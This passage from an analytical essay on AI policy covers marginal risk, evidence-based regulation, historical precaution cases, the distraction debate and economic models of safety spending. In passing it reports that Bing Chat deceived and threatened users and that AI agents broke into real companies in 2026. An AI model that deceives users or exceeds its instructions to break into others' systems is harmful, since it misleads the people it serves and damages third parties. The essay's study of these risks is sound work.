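Marginal risk usually means the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The 2025 laboratory trial measured this added risk for one kind of task by limiting half the novices to the internet. Casado uses the term more narrowly, for a *new class* of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". If voice cloning tripled the number of frauds in which a caller poses as a relative, the marginal risk would be large in the usual sense but perhaps zero in Casado's, because this kind of fraud already exists. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used* repeats the demand that new federal laws define marginal risks clearly.

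The idea is sensible for models that exist. If a library already holds the same instructions, keeping a model from repeating them protects hardly anyone. But nobody can run a trial with a model that doesn't exist yet, so a government that acts only on measured marginal risks will always wait until the capability has arrived. In the two-period example, waiting is the right policy only if late action prevents most of the damage, which Casado assumes without argument.

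He gives two examples of false alarms. People called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years, and he writes that they have had little effect on security threats. Many also feared that faked videos would swing the 2024 US presidential election, but he says there was no meaningful example of this. These are fair examples, but OpenAI's precaution with GPT-2 was minor, since it published smaller versions first and released the full model within about nine months. The alarms also concerned what weak models could do, so they are poor evidence about strong ones. His complaint about hypotheticals now looks weak in cybersecurity, because AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. Someone using his definition could still answer that break-ins are an old class of risk.

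### Who produces the evidence?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other academics, takes a milder position than Casado. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. The paper asks for strong evidence before governments pursue "highly committal policy" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). This standard fits the two-period example, in which a rule that nobody can repeal does more harm if it proves unnecessary.

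Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will overlook some risks. One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although other researchers could have learned from one.

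Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse qualities in ways that are hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap in models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

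A long run without accidents can also mislead people. Casper and colleagues point out that Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. In terms of the two-period example, those nine flights were weak evidence about *p*, the probability of disaster, and no evidence about whether anyone could limit the damage afterwards.

Researchers may be a further source of bias. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative potential of the technology. It also cites a study of a few leading universities, where 88% of the AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the seventeen academics, whose article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies.

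Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, though safety researchers have the opposite incentive. Companies can also publish embarrassing findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the break-ins of 2026. Most importantly, we can know that evidence is missing without knowing what we would learn from it. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for collecting better evidence than for any particular restriction.

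### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules make companies produce the missing information.

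They propose fifteen measures of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who revealed violations.

The academics on the other side of the dispute came to support many of the same measures. After the veto, Newsom sought help from Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, according to Courthouse News. Li was already one of the seventeen. In July 2025 all seventeen, joined by Cuéllar, Chayes and one other researcher, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for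 evidence to delay action, and this time they disclosed their own ties to companies. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the second *International AI Safety Report*.

In the two-period example, rules like these can be better than either acting fully or waiting. Suppose late action would prevent only 50% of the damage, but testing and reporting rules costing 2 would give enough warning to raise this to 90%. The total expected cost would be 2 + 14 = 16, compared with 20 for full protection now and 54 for waiting without the rules. If the rules raised the figure only to 80%, the total would be 2 + 24 = 26, and full protection would be the better choice. Process rules are therefore better than full protection only if they make late action effective enough.

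Companies may avoid writing down what they know about the dangers of their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against documenting dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that investigates its own product may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues propose requiring documentation from every developer of advanced models and letting courts compare companies' precautions, so that a company with thin records would look negligent.

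Critics might say that fifteen requirements are too many, or that the disclosed information will lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to meet the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments, and that if disclosure leads to a stricter law, it will be because legislators found the information persuasive. The second answer is convincing as long as the information is representative, since a list of incidents with no count of harmless uses could make any technology look alarming.

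The remaining disagreement is partly about which models the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, at least for process rules, because the worst result of including a harmless model is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and his co-authors don't want governments to rely on such thresholds alone. The paperwork argument addresses Newsom's concern about burdening harmless models, but not his concern about small, specialised models that are dangerous and escape the rules.

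Several governments have adopted rules of this kind. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union with their list of fifteen measures. The EU had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require the yearly independent audit that was in SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires similar disclosures and incident reports from 2027.

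The EU goes further and has, since August 2025, required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This is close to an audit, but it is discretionary and not routine. Bengio and colleagues caution that disclosure and reporting rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

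### Early warnings in the past

Both sides appeal to history, and the favourite example of those who want to act early is tobacco. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that "we should take no action" without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues set his testimony beside recent statements about AI to show how similar they sound. They also quote S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco while the company was playing down the dangers. He later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

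Tobacco is a good illustration of how an industry can distort evidence, but it is a poor analogy for a hypothetical capability. People were already dying from smoking, and researchers had linked it to lung cancer since 1950. The mistake was to ignore evidence that existed. Hiscott mentions another difference, which is that some leaders of AI companies publicly emphasise the dangers of their own products. (She adds that they may do so to persuade regulators that only the companies can manage those dangers.)

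Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear research secret is a much closer analogy. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. Nobody had produced one, and Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard patented his idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its results in the spring of 1939. That April, German scientists told their government that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

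Szilard was right about the capability years before there was proof, but his first measure failed because every leading laboratory had to agree to it. American physicists did organise effective secrecy in 1940. By then Szilard had also helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in nuclear research, because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. The German project never came close. His foresight led him both to try to slow the technology and to help speed it up, and the second effort rested partly on a mistaken forecast.

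Geneticists had more success with a temporary restriction. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, though nobody had seen this happen. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume with safety measures matched to the estimated danger. The US government turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than feared. Human insulin made by altered bacteria was on sale by 1982.

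The Asilomar rules may have been unnecessary. If so, the mistake did fairly little harm, because scientists could loosen the rules as they learned more. An AI pause would be harder to organise. Most of the geneticists worked in publicly funded laboratories, and few had large investments that depended on continuing the research, whereas AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

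The European Environment Agency has made the best-known attempt to collect such cases. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 studies of hazards such as asbestos. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked contributors to judge past decisions by what people knew at the time. It also looked for cases where precautions had proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include. But judging each case fairly does not correct for how the cases were chosen. Asbestos is in the book because it killed people, and a warning about a harmless material from the same period would never have become a famous case.

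The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill this gap by reviewing 88 alleged false alarms. It found only four clear ones, PreventionWeb reports. One was the feared return of a corn disease, which led American farmers to plant too much corn. The volume concludes that "fear of false positives is misplaced", in a passage that The Nature Institute quotes.

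The count of four false positives in 88 cases depends heavily on a strict definition. According to a critical account from Cambridge Network, a case qualified only if regulators had taken preventive action and the researchers were highly confident that the risk was low. This excluded alarms that led to no regulation and those that scientists were still debating. The other 84 cases therefore include some in which precaution was justified, but they cannot all be counted as successes. Four in 88 is also not the rate at which precautions turn out to be unnecessary, because calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary measures, including those that nobody had complained about.

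A successful precaution can also look like a false alarm. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers that might misread the new date, and very little went wrong. Either the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. edie lists this "Millennium Bug" among the cases the agency might examine later. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to compare organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that did not, because comparing predictions with outcomes won't settle it.

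People who want to wait also choose their cases with hindsight. Casado's list contains GPT-2 and faked election videos but none of the warnings that came true. A fair test would take every serious warning that experts made about new technologies in some period and see which came true.

People may have been right to act on warnings even if such a test found that most of them were false. In the two-period example, a government that pays for full protection will find nine times out of ten that the capability never arrived. Paying was still the right decision if late action would have prevented only half the damage.

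## Does concern about future AI take attention from present harms?

A false alarm about future AI wastes time as well as the money spent on precautions, because researchers, reporters and legislators could have worked on something else. Many critics of AI companies think this is happening now. They argue that people are so busy discussing whether AI will wipe out humanity that they neglect the harm it already does, such as helping fraudsters and treating job applicants unfairly.

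People who call concern about future AI a distraction may mean that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. They may also mean that it takes money and legislators' time away from those harms, or that it advertises AI products by making them sound more powerful than they are. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, voters could worry as much as ever about biased hiring software while foundations stopped paying anyone to study it.

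### "If" and "then"

The argument is older than the current dispute over AI. In the early 2000s, ethicists debated whether nanotechnology, which means engineering matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, would let people live for ever or connect their minds to machines. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) accused them of quietly dropping the word "if". It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But he argues that in the debate this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, so an improbable future is used to create a duty in the present.

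Nordmann thinks ethical concern is scarce and ethicists should not waste it on "incredible futures". While they discussed mind-reading machines, he writes, they paid too little attention to the electrodes doctors were already putting into patients' brains, which could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He contrasts this with climate change, where people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume a scientific breakthrough.

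One of his examples shows how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. Paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. A workshop on the technology suggested that at this rate they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann considered this a typical misuse of a trend line. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early, but not absurd. (Nordmann was right on another point, since the implants decode the movements a patient tries to make, not thoughts.)

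Nordmann was also dismissive about AI. Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures the world of 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not enough reason to take it seriously. His logic is sound, but there is now much more evidence for taking human-level AI seriously than there was in 2007. He also proposed that a scenario deserves scrutiny if it is the stated purpose of research that somebody is paying for now. AGI easily passes this test, because companies raise money by promising to build it. Nordmann would have ethicists ask whether anyone should accept that promise, rather than what life will be like once the companies keep it.

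A reply in the same journal in 2008 argued that how speculative a scenario is matters less than how much good it does to think about it. Ethicists who avoided everything speculative would give scientists no guidance about where their research might lead. Some unlikely outcomes are also bad enough to justify preparing for them, which is why hospitals rehearse for fires that most of them will never have. This is a good argument against ignoring a scenario just because it is improbable, but it does not answer Nordmann's point about scarcity. A rehearsal is useful only if people know what to practise, and an ethicist's time may do more good on a neglected problem than on one that hundreds of others are discussing.

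### Three critics of the AI debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, responded in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic text and images were polluting public information, and power was passing to a few people. They also objected that describing software as a mind encourages people to trust its output and hides the responsibility of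 the companies that built it.

The statement exaggerates the difference between the two sides. The letter did ask whether machines should be allowed to flood the news with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic images so that people can recognise them. But the letter may still have treated present harms as secondary, since it asked for a pause only on systems that did not yet exist.

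*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, makes a more theoretical case. It repeats Nordmann's complaint about the missing "if", arguing that people start by assuming AGI might exist and end by treating it as a fact that policy must adapt to, although whether to build it is itself a policy choice. It also argues that the two kinds of concern probably cannot coexist while advocates of work on existential risk rely on expected value, because even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, would outweigh any present injustice.

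This objection is strong against advocates who count future generations, but weaker against those who count only people now alive, because the losses this second group expects are enormous but do not outweigh everything else. Loi and colleagues also object that a government may not violate one person's basic rights because others would benefit, however many they are. That rules out some ways of reducing catastrophic risk, but the risk still matters because the people a catastrophe would kill have rights too.

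Two writers in Breakthrough Journal complained in 2026 that talk of extinction had "diverted time and attention" from the ways people might misuse AI. They come from a different political direction, having long defended technology against environmentalists' predictions of disaster. Their best example is a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. It set aside nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. The writers conclude, sensibly, that extinction is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is safe.

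But the dangers they want people to study, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, are partly hypothetical too, and Gebru and her co-authors did not include them in their list of harms. The critics agree that something is crowding out more important work, but they don't agree on what that work is. It is also doubtful that misuse has been neglected, since the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks and the 2025 laboratory trial were both studies of misuse.

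### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various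 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. (The February study asked only about capability and the May study only about the other two.)

The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings changed compared with the control group.

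| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First study to ask | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the fact that with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, with a corrected p-value of 5.1%.

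The June study did not find the fall seen in May. The 95% range for the effect, calculated from the study's figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. The June study was not an exact copy, since participants rated every statement instead of one of each type, but it was the largest of the three. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

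The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or misinformation, but they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. They also used ratings, and a respondent can rate every problem ten out of ten, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

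Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve people in AI policy, argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They find that people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract the public from present harms. It would be more likely to distract officials, donors and researchers, who hear the arguments at greater length.

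### Money and legislators' time

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, explains how concern about future AI might distract officials from present harms even if they care about both, because they have limited time and political capital. He gives the example of the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available. This exempted the products the companies were already selling, although newer models passed the threshold within about a year.

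O'Shaughnessy's other example is the 2023 testimony of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the US Senate. Altman proposed licences for AI models, but "not for what these models are capable of today". According to O'Shaughnessy, discussing future systems helped Altman avoid hard questions about privacy and copyright, and senators of both parties praised his frankness. Talk about the future clearly took up time that legislators could have spent on the present, although this was only one hearing.

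The wider record of lawmaking gives the distraction claim less support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued when concern about extinction was at a peak, also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They add that Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. Congress has followed a similar pattern. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress had passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk by then.

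Loi and colleagues suspect that money buys influence over the agenda. A fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who ran nine forums on AI policy. This is a real channel of influence, but it doesn't seem to have taken over the agenda. Only one of the forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

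The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global problems, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. That is plausible, but it answers the critics only if somebody else takes up the local problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

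There is little evidence on whether funding for future AI risks reduces funding for work on present harms from AI. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This reduced funding for work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have spent some of the money there, and a donor interested in effective altruism might well have chosen malaria or pandemics instead. Organisations that work on present harms kept receiving grants after concern about future AI surged in early 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than double its previous grant. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public.

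These grants show that the money did not disappear at once, but not how much there would have been if nobody had been talking about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to count spending on both kinds of work over many years and estimate what each donor would have funded otherwise. The evidence about laws has the same problem, because a list of the bills that passed leaves out any that legislators never had time to write.

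### Free advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but treats them as bad news. For example, if a company says its software can replace lawyers, a critic who warns that lawyers will lose their jobs is also telling potential customers that the software works. Nordmann noticed the same problem in 2007, writing that even people who reject a promised future with outrage make it more believable by arguing about it.

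Critics of present harms can make the same mistake. Someone who protests that emotion-reading software invades people's privacy is assuming that it can read emotions, and may distract from the possibility that it can't. Vinsel's point is therefore a reason to check claims about what a product can do, whether the harm is present or future. The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview was alarming, but it would not have worked well as advertising because it also covered the model's failures and the limits of the test.

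A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and disputes, called warnings of AI catastrophe "fearmongering" and argued that they encourage investment and help AI companies resist regulation. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment, though investors do have reasons to welcome large claims about AI. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

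Companies have not always behaved as if the warnings were useful to them. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to a US regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. The same year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk. This opposition is consistent with the view of Loi and colleagues, who think companies like to discuss distant risks because these don't threaten current profits, while a binding law would. A company can benefit from general talk about how powerful its future models will be and still lose from a specific report that its present model is unsafe, so the claim that warnings serve as advertising is more convincing for general talk than for specific reports.

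### Measures that serve both concerns

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the problems are connected. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone explained that the two labels combine several distinctions. "Long-term" can describe capabilities that are far off, effects that take a long time to appear, claims that are uncertain or outcomes that are extreme. These do not always go together. For example, present-day AI could slowly damage a country's elections, which would be an extreme outcome of capabilities that already exist.

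Loi and colleagues describe a similar connection, although they doubt that the two camps can work together. They suggest that human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone's survival. If they are right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Incident reporting, for example, can help address both present harms and future risks. When an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers, a report helps that company repair the damage and lets other developers check their own systems for the same flaw. Over several years, the reports would also show whether agents were exceeding their instructions more often, or in more dangerous ways, as they became more capable, which people need to know to judge the more distant risks.

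How well such a law serves both purposes depends on what it counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring system that illegally rejected women could qualify. California's SB 53 is much narrower. It covers events such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither the hiring system nor an ordinary voice-cloning fraud would count. Under a broad definition, however, officials who receive thousands of reports about minor failures may miss the most important one.

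Other measures help with only one of the two problems, so the time a developer's engineers spend on them is unavailable for the other. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the distraction argument but accept that there may be some trade-offs. Their example is cleaning bias and abusive language out of a model's training data. This could reduce discrimination now, but someone worried about losing control of future systems might think it useless for that purpose.

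Licensing creates a more direct conflict. Some people who fear future AI want companies to get a government licence before training an advanced model. O'Shaughnessy objects that small businesses and developers of open models would struggle to meet the requirements, which would leave the largest companies with less competition. Gebru and her co-authors list the concentration of power among AI's present harms, so a licensing law could make that harm worse even if it made a catastrophe less likely. Regulators can watch a few developers more closely than hundreds, but those few would control a technology that everyone else depends on.

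## How much money should go to reducing AI risk?

Governments have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this method to the risk of human extinction from AI.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure summarises what people pay to avoid small risks of death, not what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

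Jones supposes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per person.

Jones compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP while trying to avoid it. He claims only that people have accepted a cost of this size in response to a risk of death smaller than the one he considers for AI, not that it was the right amount.

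The calculation counts only what people now alive would pay for their own survival and places no value on future generations. It therefore doesn't rely on the quadrillions of possible descendants that make some arguments about extinction look like Pascal's mugging. Selfish people would still have little reason to pay voluntarily, because one person's $5,000 hardly changes the risk and everybody else's spending protects that person anyway. The money would have to come from taxes or from rules that make companies pay.

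The $5,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth only $500 a year.

### Jones's model

Jones builds a model to take account of how well the money works. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety during a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and after that the danger is over. The person chooses safety spending *x* to maximise

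*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *β* *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *y* is income, *c* is consumption, and *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing consumption brings. *V* is the wellbeing the person can expect from the rest of life, and *β* is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks *V* because it comes later. The probability of extinction, *δ*(*x*), falls as everyone spends more on reducing AI risk.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar adds as much expected future wellbeing as it takes from the present. Jones rearranges this condition into

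*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here, *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when that spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the remaining risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of their annual consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so Jones sets *v* at $10 million ÷ $56,000, or about 180. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, the product of *η*, *δ* and *v* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so he suggests spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

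For a fuller answer, he has to assume how much each amount of spending would reduce the risk. In his baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

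| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

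Recommended spending is highest when money is moderately effective at reducing AI risk. If it reduces risk only slightly, people are better off keeping it, and if it is very effective, a small amount achieves most of the possible reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in the rest, which were mostly runs in which the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. The baseline recommendation also falls to zero if the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

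### A mistake in the units

The spending recommendations based on the model are much too high by Jones's own valuation. He calculates that in the baseline, removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice that value, and removes only two-thirds of the removable risk.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. The model counts income in ten-year periods, so a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 periods. Jones enters 180 and adjusts it only for age and delay. His test for when to spend nothing has the same flaw. He writes that spending should be zero if *ξ* × *T* × *W* is less than 1. Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the value of the removable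 risk in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. But ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one, so *T* should not be in the formula. Without it, the result is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

In Jones's full equation, the starting risk and the value of life appear only as a product, so overstating the value of life tenfold has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold. The recommendation of 15.8% is therefore correct for a starting risk of 10%, and 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. With consistent units, recommended spending is zero in all eleven of his cases where people care only about themselves, and about 5% of GDP in the one case that counts a future generation.

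At the baseline level of effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over ten years is above about 2.4%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3%, which would be just enough if all of that danger fell within ten years, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would be far too low. (Whether anyone should rely on either number is a separate question.)

The mistake does not affect the simpler calculation. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost $8,500 per American. At $10 million per life, that is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, or a little under a tenth of a 1% risk. In Jones's baseline, it would lower the chance by only about 0.03 points. But the baseline is a guess, and the spending would be worthwhile if it were three times as effective. Concern for one's own life can therefore justify large safety budgets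 without counting future generations, but only if the spending is considerably more effective than Jones assumes or the risk is higher.

### The price of perfect safety

*The Economics of p(doom)* arrives at much larger numbers. It models a planner who acts for all of humanity and can choose between two futures in which AI takes over the economy and growth speeds up to as much as 30% a year. One is perfectly safe, and the other carries some risk of extinction. The planner asks what share of consumption people could give up every year, forever, in the safe future and still be as well off as in the risky one.

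If *W*₁ is total wellbeing in the safe future, *W*₂ is expected wellbeing in the risky one, and *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, the share is

1 − e^(−*ρ*(*W*₁ − *W*₂)).

This formula assumes every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year. Avoiding certain extinction a hundred years after the takeover is worth 92%.

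These figures are so high partly because the formula assumes that the spending eliminates the risk. The planner also values an endless future of explosive growth, whereas Jones's representative person values only the few decades left in their own life. Future generations therefore count in the planner's calculation, although the discount rate reduces their weight.

*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that present underinvestment in safety is "colossal". This doesn't follow from willingness to pay alone. Someone with a fatal disease might give everything they own for a cure, but that isn't a reason to buy treatments that don't work. How much to spend on safety also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

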